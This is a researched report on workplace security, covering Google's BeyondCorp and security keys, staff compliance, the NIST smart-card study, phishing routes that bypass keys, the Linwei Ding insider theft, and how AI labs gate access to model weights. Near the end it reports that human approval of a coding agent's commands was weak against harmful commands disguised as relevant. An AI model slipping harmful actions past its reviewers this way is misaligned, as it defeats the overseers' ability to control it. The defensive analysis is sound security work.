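Google's later accounts don't establish whether the last VPN users have moved. *How Google Does It* (Schiffman and Ghali, November 2025) states that being inside the corporate network "grants no inherent privileges". That is consistent with the end of the privileged network in Google's offices, but it doesn't mention the VPN. Valente and Zalewski labeled BeyondCorp "Legacy" in May 2026, and *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) called its adoption inside Google a success. The 2023 article remains the most recent detailed description of the remaining VPN users.

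## Why did staff keep the controls instead of working around them?

Google's staff probably kept the new controls because they took less effort than the old ones for most of their work. Google also closed the old access routes, controlled the computers and software involved, and looked for problems before they reached users. Its executives backed the project. All this happened over the same few years, so the public record can't show how much each factor contributed. Google's published accounts also don't include a count of how often staff worked around the controls.

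### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying, for themselves and for the company, and will put up with only a limited total of effort. They called this limit the compliance budget and thought companies should manage it like a financial budget. An employee who has used it up may ignore the next rule, even a sensible one that takes little time.

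Sasse explained in the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the burden people perceive matters more than the burden that can be measured, and that it builds up from one task to the next. It includes mental effort, delays, and having to start work again after an interruption. Sasse's examples include 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Some staff worked around the controls by using mouse-jigglers and toy dipping birds to keep screens from locking, while others copied restricted documents and emailed them.

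Seventeen interviews are enough to learn people's reasons, but not how common each reason is. The budget also has no unit of measurement, so it's easy to explain any behavior afterwards by saying that staff who complied had budget left and staff who didn't had run out. The idea becomes useful when we can use it to predict behavior, for example that removing one burden will make people more willing to accept another.

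Later interviews support the general idea. *Comply or die is dead* analyzed 126 employees' reasons for breaking security rules and found a perceived conflict between security and productive work. Employees may blame their workload rather than admit to carelessness, but the same complaint came up in a much larger group.

### Herley's argument for ignoring advice

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that people who reject security advice are often right to. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, reasoned that advice does more good than harm only if

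Δ*C* < Δ*p* × *H*

Here Δ*C* is the extra effort the advice takes, Δ*p* is how much it reduces a person's chance of becoming a victim, and *H* is the harm a victim suffers. If an attack hits 1% of people a year and each victim loses 10 hours, the average loss is six minutes per person per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does.

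Herley applied this to the advice to check web addresses for signs of phishing. He used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and again assumed that each victim lost 10 hours, which put the average loss at 2.22 minutes per user a year. Reading addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as it would save even if it prevented every attack.

The calculation gives a different result for a company. Herley was writing about consumers, whose banks usually refunded stolen money, so the victims mainly lost time. A stolen login at Google could expose source code or customers' data. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 10,000 has a login stolen each year and each theft loses the company 100,000 hours of work. That averages 10 hours per employee per year, which would justify about two and a half minutes of effort per employee every working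 day if it prevented every theft.

But the company bears nearly all of that loss. An employee who thinks only about their own time has much the same reason to refuse as Herley's bank customer. The company can respond by making the control easier to use or by taking away the choice.

A security key meets Herley's condition if it takes less effort than the method it replaces and is at least as safe, because Δ*C* is then negative. We can conclude this without knowing how common attacks are or how much harm they do. The browser and the key also do the address check that Herley thought took too much effort for people to do themselves.

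Herley recommended withdrawing old advice, because otherwise each new rule adds to those already in place, but noted that the person who withdraws a rule gets no benefit. Google withdrew the codes and, for most work, the VPN. If it had kept them and added the new controls, staff would have used up far more of their compliance budget.

Herley calculated that ignoring advice can be efficient, but that doesn't prove people ignore it for that reason. They may misjudge the effort, as the German employees did when they overestimated the time a key saved. To predict what staff will do, an employer has to find out how much effort they think a control takes.

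### Five explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The new control took less effort than the old one | People switch before they have to, and keep the old route only where the new one is slower or doesn't work |
| Google closed the old route | Use rises when the old route closes, and people go back if it reopens |
| Google controlled the browser, laptops and applications | The same controls cause more trouble at organizations that depend on other companies' products |
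| The rollout found breakages before users did | Most of the trouble comes from programs that the tests missed |
| Management insisted | People comply even with a control they dislike, and compliance slips when executives lose interest |

#### Less effort

The timing supports this explanation for security keys. Most staff had switched to them by late 2015, more than a year before Google began requiring everyone to use them. The keys were also faster than the devices they replaced, and BeyondCorp removed a step from remote work.

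The growth in exceptions is weaker evidence than it first appears. Exceptions grew where the new route didn't fit the work, but an engineer whose design program couldn't run through the access proxy had no way to comply. People who could use the new route but avoided it because it was slower would be better evidence. The closest cases in Google's accounts are programs that ran too slowly through the proxy to be useful.

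Some staff also asked for the VPN or an exemption even when the new route would have been easier. They were reacting to the effort they expected, which Beautement and colleagues had included among the burdens people weigh. The training for new employees that Escobedo and colleagues described changed those expectations but not the work involved.

#### A closed route

Google often closed the old access route after people had stopped needing it, as with its automatic rule for withdrawing the VPN. This suggests that the closures weren't why most people first switched.

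The privileged network is a better test because full-time employees could return to it by granting themselves an exception. If most of them had found BeyondCorp a serious burden, many could have claimed to need one of the listed programs, yet Google moved most of its staff. The test isn't perfect, because some employees may not have known about the list or wanted to make a false claim.

Removing the old login method probably matters more when it is quicker than the new one. The employees in Bochum, for example, mostly kept using passwords while they had the choice. Removing the old method also improves security whatever staff prefer, because an attacker can use a phished code for as long as the company accepts codes.

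#### Control of the technology

Google makes the Chrome browser, manages its employees' laptops and wrote many of the applications they use, so it could set up the new route for its staff and block workarounds such as opening an internal application from a home computer.

Other organizations had more trouble, as this explanation predicts, because they depended on software that didn't accept keys. In CISO Platform's *Lessons from Our Zero Trust Journey*, a Google employee guessed that other companies would find it very hard to match the reliability of Google's infrastructure.

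Control of the technology can't by itself fully explain why staff accepted the new system, because a company can use that control to build something unpleasant. At Google, it helped mostly because the company used it to reduce effort for staff and close old access routes.

#### Finding breakages first

Google tested computers against the new network's rules before moving them, and few of its support requests concerned BeyondCorp. Google said in June 2019 that the project team included advocates for employees and the help desk. The team told staff about changes early enough to get their comments and revise the plan before enforcing it. The aim was to make the move "zero-touch or invisible".

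This would have protected the compliance budget, because when something breaks in the middle of a task, people have to wait, find the fault and often start again. But Peck and colleagues' support figures don't separate people whose computers Google had tested from those it moved by default, so they can't show how much the tests helped. Exceptions grew after Google stopped analyzing traffic for difficult programs, which is consistent with this explanation, but the loss of management support during the same period could also have caused the growth.

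#### Management's insistence

Google advised other companies to get executive support early and keep it, because "with a mandate, you can ask for support from lots of different groups". Executives put pressure on the teams that had to change their programs, which is different from threatening to punish someone who breaks a rule. Ordinary employees mostly saw the results of those changes.

*Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) cites evidence that severe penalties can stop people from breaking rules, but it also warns that heavy-handed enforcement creates tension between security staff and other employees, and that persuasion has limits when a rule gets in the way of people's work. If Google's staff had kept the controls mainly because the company insisted, some would probably have complied resentfully and hidden their workarounds, which support records wouldn't reveal.

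Insisting on the controls probably did matter for reluctant staff. The telecommunications company mentioned earlier found that some employees wouldn't use keys until it required them. Insisting also mattered for difficult programs, because somebody had to make their owners do the work.

The evidence suggests that the typical Google employee kept the controls mainly because they reduced effort, which was possible because Google controlled the technology. Removing the old access method and requiring the new one probably mattered most for the last holdouts. A company could test this by giving keys to two similar offices and leaving codes available in only one, but Google has not published such a comparison.

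### What happened with US government smart cards

The US government required a similar technology across its agencies, and the results show that a requirement achieves little by itself. Under Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12, agencies had to adopt Personal Identity Verification (PIV) cards, which are identity badges with a chip that holds cryptographic certificates. Employees log in by putting the card in a reader and entering a PIN. By the end of 2011, 89% of the federal workforce had a card.

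NIST staff began receiving cards in 2008, but at first could use them only to enter buildings. When NIST tried the cards for logging in to computers two years later, many participants had forgotten PINs they had never used.

Paul, Morse and colleagues (2011) followed 24 NIST employees for 10 weeks as they began to log in with the cards. *Usability of PIV Smartcards for Logical Access* (Morse, Theofanos and colleagues, 2012) gives the full account. The 24 were volunteers from a trial of 100 people. Ten did technical work, eight administrative and six support. The researchers visited them at their desks, interviewed them, and asked them to keep diaries and answer surveys. The employees could still log in with a password whenever they liked, but they knew that most NIST staff would soon have to use the cards.

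Setting up the cards went badly. Before participants could start, the security office had to update their certificates. A software fault spoiled the update for about 30% of participants, who had to return for another, and a process that should have taken half an hour took two or three times as long.

Once the cards worked, people often left them behind:

- Thirteen of the 24 left a card in the reader at least once, usually while visiting a colleague or going to the restroom.
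- Six left a card there overnight, and one of them drove back to get it.
- Three left a card in the reader after going out of an access-controlled area, and needed their older badge to get back in.
- Three left a card at home and logged in with a password.

Some of these lapses had physical causes. One participant moved a card reader away from the middle of the desk to tidy up and then began to forget the card. Another switched to a keyboard with a built-in reader, where the card was easier to see, and preferred it. Two participants deliberately left their cards next to the reader when they went out, one of them because nobody could, in that participant's view, use the computer without the PIN.

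On most of these computers, removing the card from the reader locked the screen. If an employee left the card behind and didn't lock the screen another way, a passer-by could use the computer until it locked itself after 15 minutes. Employees who had logged in with a password, perhaps because the computer showed the password box first, could take their card and still leave the screen unlocked.

Yet 21 of the 24 participants said they would recommend the cards to colleagues. Nine had noticed that logging in took 10 to 30 seconds longer than with a password, but most still considered the cards faster and easier overall. The main attraction was the PIN, which had six to eight digits and never expired. NIST's passwords expired every 90 days, and their minimum length rose from 10 to 12 characters a week into the study. Morse and colleagues concluded that personal benefits shaped people's opinions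 more than any increase in security did.

The government's smart cards took more handling than a password but less remembering, and people cared about the remembering. This complicates the idea that the cards failed because they added friction. Theofanos, Garfinkel and Choong (2016) argued in *Secure and usable enterprise authentication* that smart cards were likely to be more secure and more usable than a strong password combined with a phone or a code-generating device. Google made a similar comparison when it chose keys over codes.

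The clearest difference from Google was that NIST had less control over the technology. It used other companies' software, and when some participants moved from Windows XP to Windows 7, removing the card no longer locked the screen by default. Few web applications accepted the cards. Local support teams controlled some of the computers, so the project's technicians couldn't install the software themselves.

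Help from people also seems to have mattered. After the trial, Morse and colleagues surveyed participants, including those the researchers hadn't visited. Of the 20 respondents from the closely studied group, 17 found the cards easier than passwords, compared with 10 of the 21 others. Only 21 of the 76 people outside the closely studied group replied, and the attention may have made those inside it more enthusiastic. But those inside it had also learned tricks from the researchers, such as pressing Escape to bring up the PIN box.

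The study therefore supports the explanations about effort and control, and suggests that insistence alone is not a sufficient explanation. It didn't test how people behave when passwords stop working, because participants could always use a password instead.

### Is a key that stays in the computer the same lapse?

Many Google employees left their security keys in the USB port every day, as the NIST participants did by mistake. Google had given these employees keys meant to stay in the port, and it didn't depend on anyone removing them.

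This gives up almost no protection against a distant attacker, because the key's position doesn't help a phishing site or malware. Staff are also less likely to arrive at work without a key. At NIST, the three people who left their cards at home used their passwords instead. Staff need to have their keys with them if a company wants to stop accepting weaker logins, so a key that nobody has to remember makes that change easier.

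Keeping the key in the laptop weakens protection against someone nearby. A thief who takes the laptop also gets the key and the certificate that identifies the machine. If the key has no PIN, the remaining obstacles are the laptop's own lock and the employee's password, which the thief may already have obtained by phishing. A thief who takes a smart card and its reader still needs the PIN, which a fake website can't collect through an ordinary password login.

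Leaving the key in the laptop also removes a reminder to lock the screen. Several NIST participants thought taking the card with them had improved their habits, and one said it forced them to secure the computer each time they left the office. If the key stays in, the company has to rely on a timer or on the employee remembering to lock the screen. A colleague who sits down at an unlocked laptop can touch the key as easily as its owner can.

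This trade-off made sense for most of Google's staff, but it is less attractive for anyone a thief or dishonest colleague might target. Those employees could use a key that requires a PIN and take it with them, though they would sometimes forget the key.

### The workarounds nobody counted

Google published login times, support figures and praise from its staff. Later accounts also praise the system, including a post on CISO Platform that calls the result "butter-smooth". None of this measures workarounds. A satisfied employee might still use a workaround, and an employee whose workaround succeeds has no reason to contact support.

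The NIST study shows how much support records can miss. Only five of the 41 people who answered the final survey had called the help desk about a problem with the cards, but 29 said they had unintentionally left a card in the reader during the day. The researchers learned about such lapses, and about the cards left on desks, by visiting people and asking.

BeyondCorp would have blocked some familiar workarounds, but others would have remained possible:

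- An employee could use a mouse-jiggler to keep the screen from locking.
- Someone could let a colleague use a laptop that was already logged in.
- A person with permission to open a document could copy its contents and send them to someone without permission.

Each of these uses access that Google has already granted, so the proxy might record nothing unusual.

People can also avoid a control without breaking any rule. Sasse listed employees who stopped answering email from home, didn't take a company laptop, or gave up working with outside organizations because security made it too much trouble. Google openly allowed one form of avoidance, letting some staff choose a lower trust tier in return for more control over their machines. That option may have prevented workarounds, but Google didn't report how many people chose it or why.

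To count workarounds properly, Google could search its records for unapproved tunnels and shared accounts, watch a sample of people at work, and ask staff anonymously what they do when a control gets in the way. Each method has gaps, and people are more likely to admit to leaving a key in a laptop than to copying restricted files. Google already had some of the necessary data in traffic samples from its routers, which did contain unauthorized traffic. It has not published how much of that traffic came from forgotten programs and how much from employees deliberately working around the controls.

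## What do these controls stop, and what gets past them?

Security keys stop an attacker who has phished an employee's password from logging in with it, as they did in a well-documented attack in 2022. They do much less against an attacker who steals a session after login, talks a help desk into resetting an account, or persuades an employee to approve a malicious application. Neither keys nor BeyondCorp can prevent employees from copying material their jobs allow them to open.

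### Google's record

A Google spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity in July 2018 that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers since implementing security keys at Google". The article opens with a different claim, that no one had successfully phished the work account of any of Google's more than 85,000 employees since early 2017.

The difference matters because an attacker can phish a password and still not take over the account. The spokesperson's statement doesn't rule out that this happened often, and it covers only the takeovers that Google knew about.

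Even if Google would have noticed every takeover, the period was too short to show that the risk was zero. From early 2017 to July 2018, 85,000 employees used their accounts for a combined 127,500 years or so. By a standard rule of thumb, if nothing happens in *n* trials, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Google could therefore have faced a rate as high as about two takeovers a year across the company.

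Google didn't say how many takeovers it had suffered before it introduced the keys, so outsiders can't work out how many the keys prevented. Other controls may also have helped. BeyondCorp was checking employees' devices during the same years, and the spokesperson said that how often staff had to use their keys depended on the sensitivity of the application and the user's risk at that moment.

The claim is still informative, because attackers had strong reasons to target Google's staff, and the design of the keys is a separate reason to expect few attacks to succeed.

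### The text messages at Cloudflare and Twilio

An attack on Cloudflare, which provides network and security services to websites, was a better test of the keys (Cloudflare, 2022). On 20 July 2022, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received text messages within one minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, which the identity company Okta provides. The attacker had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to find it.

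The fake page sent each password to the attacker immediately and then asked for a one-time code. Three employees entered their passwords, and the attacker tried to log in with them. Cloudflare's login records show that these attempts used the correct passwords but failed the second-factor check. The company required a security key for every application and didn't use one-time codes, so the three employees had no code to enter.

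This is stronger evidence than Google's statement because it records what happened when an attacker had working passwords. If three of 76 recipients respond, an attacker can expect to get one password by texting only about 25 people.

Cloudflare's quick response alone wouldn't have protected the accounts. Employees began reporting the messages within about a minute. The hosting company took the site down 36 minutes later, and Cloudflare finished resetting the stolen passwords 11 minutes after that. An attacker relaying one-time codes could have logged in long before then.

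Twilio, which provides messaging and phone services to other businesses, disclosed in August that a targeted phishing attack had compromised it. Cloudflare found evidence on the attacker's server that the same attacker had targeted Twilio. This attacker could therefore succeed elsewhere, but the comparison doesn't establish that keys alone explain the different results, because Cloudflare did not describe how Twilio's employees logged in or how many received messages.

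Cloudflare also credited security products that it sells. The login records support the credit it gave to the keys, but the attack didn't test all of Cloudflare's other defenses. For example, the fake page was designed to download a remote-control program after collecting the code. No employee got that far, so Cloudflare could only predict that its laptop security software would have blocked the program. An attacker who controlled an employee's laptop might not have needed to log in.

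Attackers no longer have to build their own relays. Cloudflare described how Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service targeted in a global operation, had abused Cloudflare's own platform to relay login requests and steal passwords and codes. A company that still relies on codes therefore has to defend against customers of such services as well as the people who can write the software.

### Four routes that leave the key intact

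One reader of the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that keys only push attackers toward malware and other methods. Krebs agreed that keys don't stop every attack, but questioned whether that was a reason not to use them. Keys are still worth using, though a company that adopts them should expect attackers to try the other methods more often.

| Route | What the attacker gains | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
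| Stolen session | A cookie that stands in for a completed login | Binding the session to one device |
| Fallback login | A code or approval that the account still accepts | Removing weaker login methods |
| Account recovery | A new second factor on the employee's account | Stricter checks before a reset |
| Approved application | A token that lets software read data directly | Restricting which applications can connect |

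### Stolen sessions

After an employee logs in with a key, the browser uses a session cookie to keep them logged in. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains how attackers typically steal one. The employee installs malware by mistake, which copies the browser's cookies to the attacker's server. The attacker can then open the account on another computer without the password or the key. Because cookies often last a long time, thieves can also sell them.

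Ackerman and colleagues, who work on cookie theft at Google, argued that software alone can't reliably prevent it on any operating system. Malware with enough access can read the same files and memory as the browser. Companies used to look for signs that somebody was using a stolen cookie, but persistent attackers could often avoid detection.

Google's solution is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which makes a copied cookie useless after a short time:

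1. When the employee logs in, the computer's security chip creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key can't leave the chip.
2. The website issues a session cookie that expires soon.
3. To get the next cookie, Chrome must prove that it can still use the private key.

An attacker who copies the cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires. The employee doesn't have to do anything, because Chrome renews the cookie in the background.

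This defense became widely available only in 2026. Google released it for Chrome on Windows in April and said macOS support would follow. On 28 May, Google Workspace announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that the defense was on by default for business and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. Administrators can't turn it off, but they can combine it with context-aware access rules. Ackerman and colleagues reported a significant reduction in session theft after an earlier release, but gave no figure.

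Several gaps remained in April. Other websites have to add support before their cookies get this protection. Many companies use single sign-on, where an employee logs in to one central system that opens sessions with other applications. Google was still developing a way to tie all those sessions to the same device. It was also exploring a version for computers without a security chip.

DBSC stops a copied cookie from working on another computer for long, but malware that stays on the laptop may still be able to use the account from there. DBSC also can't replace security keys, because if an attacker uses a phished code to log in on their own computer, the website will bind the new session to that computer.

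BeyondCorp already gave Google's internal applications some protection against stolen cookies. The access proxy checks the device's certificate as well as the user's login, so a cookie copied to an unknown machine shouldn't be enough to get in. That check doesn't protect outside services that accept the cookie directly, without the proxy.

### Fallback login methods

If an account accepts either a security key or a one-time code, an attacker can ignore the key and phish the code. A fake login page might claim that the key isn't working and ask for the code instead. Ulqinaku, Assal and colleagues called this a downgrade attack in *Is Real-time Phishing Eliminated with FIDO?* (2021).

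Attackers can move victims to a weaker login method, and people sometimes mistake this downgrade for a flaw in the keys. In July 2025 the security company Expel reported that attackers had bypassed FIDO logins. Goodin (2025) examined the report in *Phishers have found a way to downgrade—not bypass—FIDO MFA* and concluded that the attackers had downgraded the logins instead.

The following month, Yaniv Miron, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, showed that attackers could adapt existing phishing tools to steer people away from passkeys. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity firm flags FIDO authentication downgrade phishing attack risk* contrasted this method with earlier downgrade attacks, which affected only certain FIDO login setups. According to CyberInsider, nobody had yet seen Proofpoint's method in a real campaign, but the downgrade attack in Expel's report was real.

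Fixing a break in FIDO would require new standards or new keys, whereas a company can prevent a downgrade by changing its own settings. Cloudflare had done this before the 2022 attack by requiring keys everywhere instead of codes.

Security keys are available now, but many companies can't use them everywhere because some older programs and remote desktops don't support them. A company can limit the damage by allowing login codes only for those systems. If it allows codes on an employee's central account, an attacker who obtains one can reach every application that account opens.

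### Account recovery and the help desk

Once a company has removed fallback login methods, an employee who loses every key needs somebody to restore access. An attacker can pretend to be that employee and ask the help desk for a reset. The help desk may then give the attacker a temporary login or let them register a new key, so the attacker doesn't need to steal the old key or break its cryptography.

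Attackers also pretend to be the help desk. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (January 2026), from Google's incident response business Mandiant, described a series of data thefts linked to ShinyHunters, a name criminals use when demanding money for stolen data. The attackers phoned employees and used fake login pages with the victim company's branding to collect the employees' single sign-on credentials. They then registered their own devices as second factors on those accounts.

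Registering a device is more useful to an attacker than stealing a single-use code, because the device can approve further logins until somebody removes it. If the company only changes the employee's password, the attacker's device stays registered and can approve logins again if the attacker obtains the new password.

Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026) reported that the incidents began in early to mid-January and included attacks on Okta's customers. The attackers were targeting more types of cloud service, possibly to find more sensitive data for extortion. NCC-CSIRT (2026), a Nigerian government security team, warned that the campaign threatened companies whose logins relied on typed codes, text messages, push approvals (phone prompts that employees tap to accept) or help-desk resets.

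A company that accepts only security keys should resist fake login pages, because the keys won't sign login requests from them. It is still exposed if its help desk replaces keys for anyone who sounds convincing on the phone.

The company can reduce that risk by requiring employees to use an existing key when they register a new one. If an employee has lost all their keys, the help desk can check their identity in person or call a number already on file. It should also notify the employee through their usual contact details, so that they quickly learn of any reset they didn't request.

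These checks take time. If 2% of employees at a company of 85,000 lost access each year, the help desk would handle 1,700 resets, or about seven every working day, and an attacker would need to fool it only once. Spare keys reduce the number of resets.

Account recovery depends on written procedures and on how well support staff follow them under pressure. Companies have no feature like DBSC that they can turn on to protect it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) warned that attackers were increasingly targeting IT support staff to get into companies.

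### Applications that employees approve

Employees often connect one online service to another, for example to let a scheduling program read their calendar. Most services do this through a standard called OAuth. The employee approves the connection, and the service gives the program a token that allows it to read or change certain data. The program can then use the token, often for months, without anyone touching a security key.

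Attackers exploited this in a series of thefts from companies that use Salesforce, whose software stores customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group described the method on 4 June 2025. The attackers phoned employees, claimed to be from IT support, and guided them to the genuine Salesforce page for connecting applications. There, the employees approved what looked like a legitimate data-transfer tool but was a version the attackers controlled. In some cases they had named it "My Ticket Portal" to match their story.

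A security key can't prevent this because the employee is on the real website. If Salesforce asks for a key before connecting the application, the web origin is correct, so the key signs as usual. The employee may think touching the key is part of fixing an IT problem.

On 5 August, Google added that in June the attackers had reached one of its own Salesforce systems, which held contact details and notes about small and medium businesses. Google reported that they took basic business information, most of it already public, during "a small window of time" before it cut off their access. It described the activity as similar to the other thefts, but didn't say whether an employee had approved an application or given up a login.

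The incident shows why a record of no account takeovers is weak evidence about whether attackers can deceive staff in other ways. It doesn't disprove Google's 2018 claim, which was made seven years earlier, and a malicious application can take data without anyone taking over an employee's account.

Google Threat Intelligence Group recommended that companies let only a few trusted administrators approve new applications, keep a list of permitted applications, and restrict the network addresses from which those applications can connect. It also recommended limiting who can export data in bulk. Monitoring can also reduce the loss. In one theft, the attackers had taken only about 10% of the data when the victim noticed and cut off their access. In another, they tested the system with small requests and then extracted entire tables.

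#### When the approved application is genuine

Checking applications before approval doesn't help if an attacker later compromises a legitimate one. Salesloft Drift, a sales and marketing tool, included a chatbot that companies could put on their websites and connect to Salesforce. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that attackers had accessed its development platform between March and June 2025. The attackers stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services.

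Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the attackers used those tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys that might open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

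Google was not a Drift customer, so this was separate from the June theft from its own system. But the attackers used Drift tokens to read email from a very small number of accounts belonging to customers of Google Workspace, Google's office software. Google revoked those tokens and suspended the connection between Drift and Workspace.

Cloudflare, whose security keys had blocked the 2022 attack, was among the hundreds of companies affected. Cloudflare (2025) reported that an attacker used a stolen Drift credential to enter its Salesforce system on 12 August. The attacker spent several days studying the system, then on 17 August copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the problem from Salesforce and Salesloft six days later.

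Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or other secrets into their support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs use to access customers' Cloudflare accounts. It found no suspicious activity involving the tokens and replaced them all. The theft did not extend to Cloudflare's own services or infrastructure.

Cloudflare had already connected Drift to Salesforce, and in this attack Salesforce accepted the token as proof that the request came from Drift. So the attacker didn't have to deceive a Cloudflare employee. Cloudflare could have required a security key for every employee login and still lost the data.

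Cloudflare responded by disconnecting all outside applications from Salesforce. It reconnected them with new credentials and stricter controls, and began replacing those credentials every week. Weekly replacement might have made the stolen tokens useless in this case, since the attackers took them by June and used them in August. It wouldn't help against an intruder who was still inside the supplier's systems and could steal each new token.

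Cloudflare also recommended giving each outside application only the data it needs and restricting where its credentials work. A company could then prevent a website chatbot from reading years of support cases, even if the chatbot's supplier seems trustworthy. Alerts on large exports are useful too, but when the final copy takes three minutes, a security analyst probably wouldn't read the alert in time, so the system has to block the export automatically.

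These defenses were available in 2025, but each company had to set them up for every service it used. DBSC doesn't yet solve this problem because it protects browser cookies, while a token like Drift's passes directly between two companies' servers.

### The insider: Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential information about the company's AI infrastructure over about a year. He had permission to see it, so he didn't need to steal anyone's login.

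The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* set out the charges in March 2024. Google had hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centers. His job gave him access to confidential information about the centers' hardware, software, and the AI models they ran.

According to the indictment, Ding uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He allegedly copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this avoided Google's data loss prevention systems, which look for confidential material leaving the company.

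The indictment counted more than 500 files. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The pages described:

- Google's Tensor Processing Units, the chips it designs for AI, and its systems based on graphics processors
- the software that lets thousands of chips work together to train and run large models
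- a network card that Google designed for fast communication inside its AI supercomputers.

The department's list does not include model weights. Ding took information about how to build and run the machines that train a model. A competitor would still have to turn that information into a working system.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could produce an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023 and left Google within two weeks.

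The indictment also alleged that in the same month Ding let another Google employee scan his access badge at the entrance to a Google building, making it appear that he was working in his US office when he was in China. The department's statement on the verdict doesn't repeat the allegation, and neither statement accuses the colleague of taking part in the theft.

#### The trial and what followed

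In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft. The Justice Department celebrated the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but the espionage verdicts were later set aside.

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven economic espionage convictions but upheld the seven theft convictions. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), and Chhabria found too little evidence of this.

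On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. By October he was appealing, and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

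#### Why better authentication wouldn't have helped

A security key helps confirm that the person logging in is Ding, so it doesn't stop Ding himself. BeyondCorp's other checks have the same limitation, because his laptop belonged to Google and his job entitled him to the files. The access proxy could have checked every request correctly and still given him access to each file he copied.

The alleged use of the badge illustrates that a badge reader can't confirm who is carrying the badge. Similarly, a security key's touch test shows only that somebody is present. A PIN or fingerprint makes a key harder to lend, but an employee can still unlock it for a colleague.

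Stricter authorization can limit what an insider takes. If Ding had needed information about only one type of chip, Google could have denied him access to files about the others. But an engineer who develops software for a whole data center can't do the work without access to many of the files about it.

Monitoring could also stop the theft, though a patient insider can make that difficult. Spread evenly from May 2022 to April 2023, 2,000 pages would be about nine per working day, which might not trigger an alarm for unusually large downloads. Data loss prevention checks what leaves the company as well as how much, but Ding allegedly got past it by changing the files' format.

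The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credited Google with detecting the copying and reporting it, but did not say when. Detection helped prosecutors bring a case, but it couldn't undo nearly a year of uploads. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted the judge's description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A more careful insider could be harder to catch.

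Two-party control addresses the problem more directly by requiring a second person to approve access. It works only if that person understands the request and is willing to refuse it. A colleague who would scan someone else's badge as a favor might approve a file request just as readily.

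## How do AI laboratories control access to model weights today?

At the AI companies that describe their practice, an employee who needs model weights must request temporary access, and someone else must approve it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detail. It requires a security key for each request and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It does not promise to stop a dishonest employee who can already request access, or a foreign government that specifically targets the company.

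### A request for weights at Anthropic

Anthropic described its process for controlling access to model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass killing. Filters block dangerous answers, but a thief with the weights could run the model without the filters.

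According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights goes through four steps:

1. The employee authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a justification.
3. A second person approves the request at the time.
4. The permission lasts for a limited period, then expires automatically.

An attacker who takes over the laptop of an engineer with permanent access could start copying weights immediately. Under two-party control, the attacker needs a touch of the engineer's security key, a believable reason for access and a colleague's approval. The attacker could still wait until the engineer gets temporary access for real work and try to use that access before it expires.

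Anthropic had planned this by October 2024, according to its log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). That month's entry proposed temporary access that required a hardware prompt, a justification and an employee's approval. The company also planned research tools that don't give users direct access to weights. These would let a researcher test how a model responds without being able to copy it.

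Anthropic hasn't published how many people can request access, how long permission lasts or how often approvers refuse, so outsiders can't judge how carefully approvers check requests. Approvers could become careless, as Anthropic employees seem to have done with a different kind of approval. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes how employees review commands from its coding agent before they run. These reviews seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly every command was harmless and people had stopped being careful. Requests for weights should be rarer, which may help approvers stay alert.

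Programs need a different check from people, because the servers that run Claude for customers have to use the weights continuously, with nobody there to touch a key. An employee who could secretly change the servers' software might make it send the weights elsewhere. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that handles weights and security systems, and a cryptographic signature on each change. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

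### What surrounds the request

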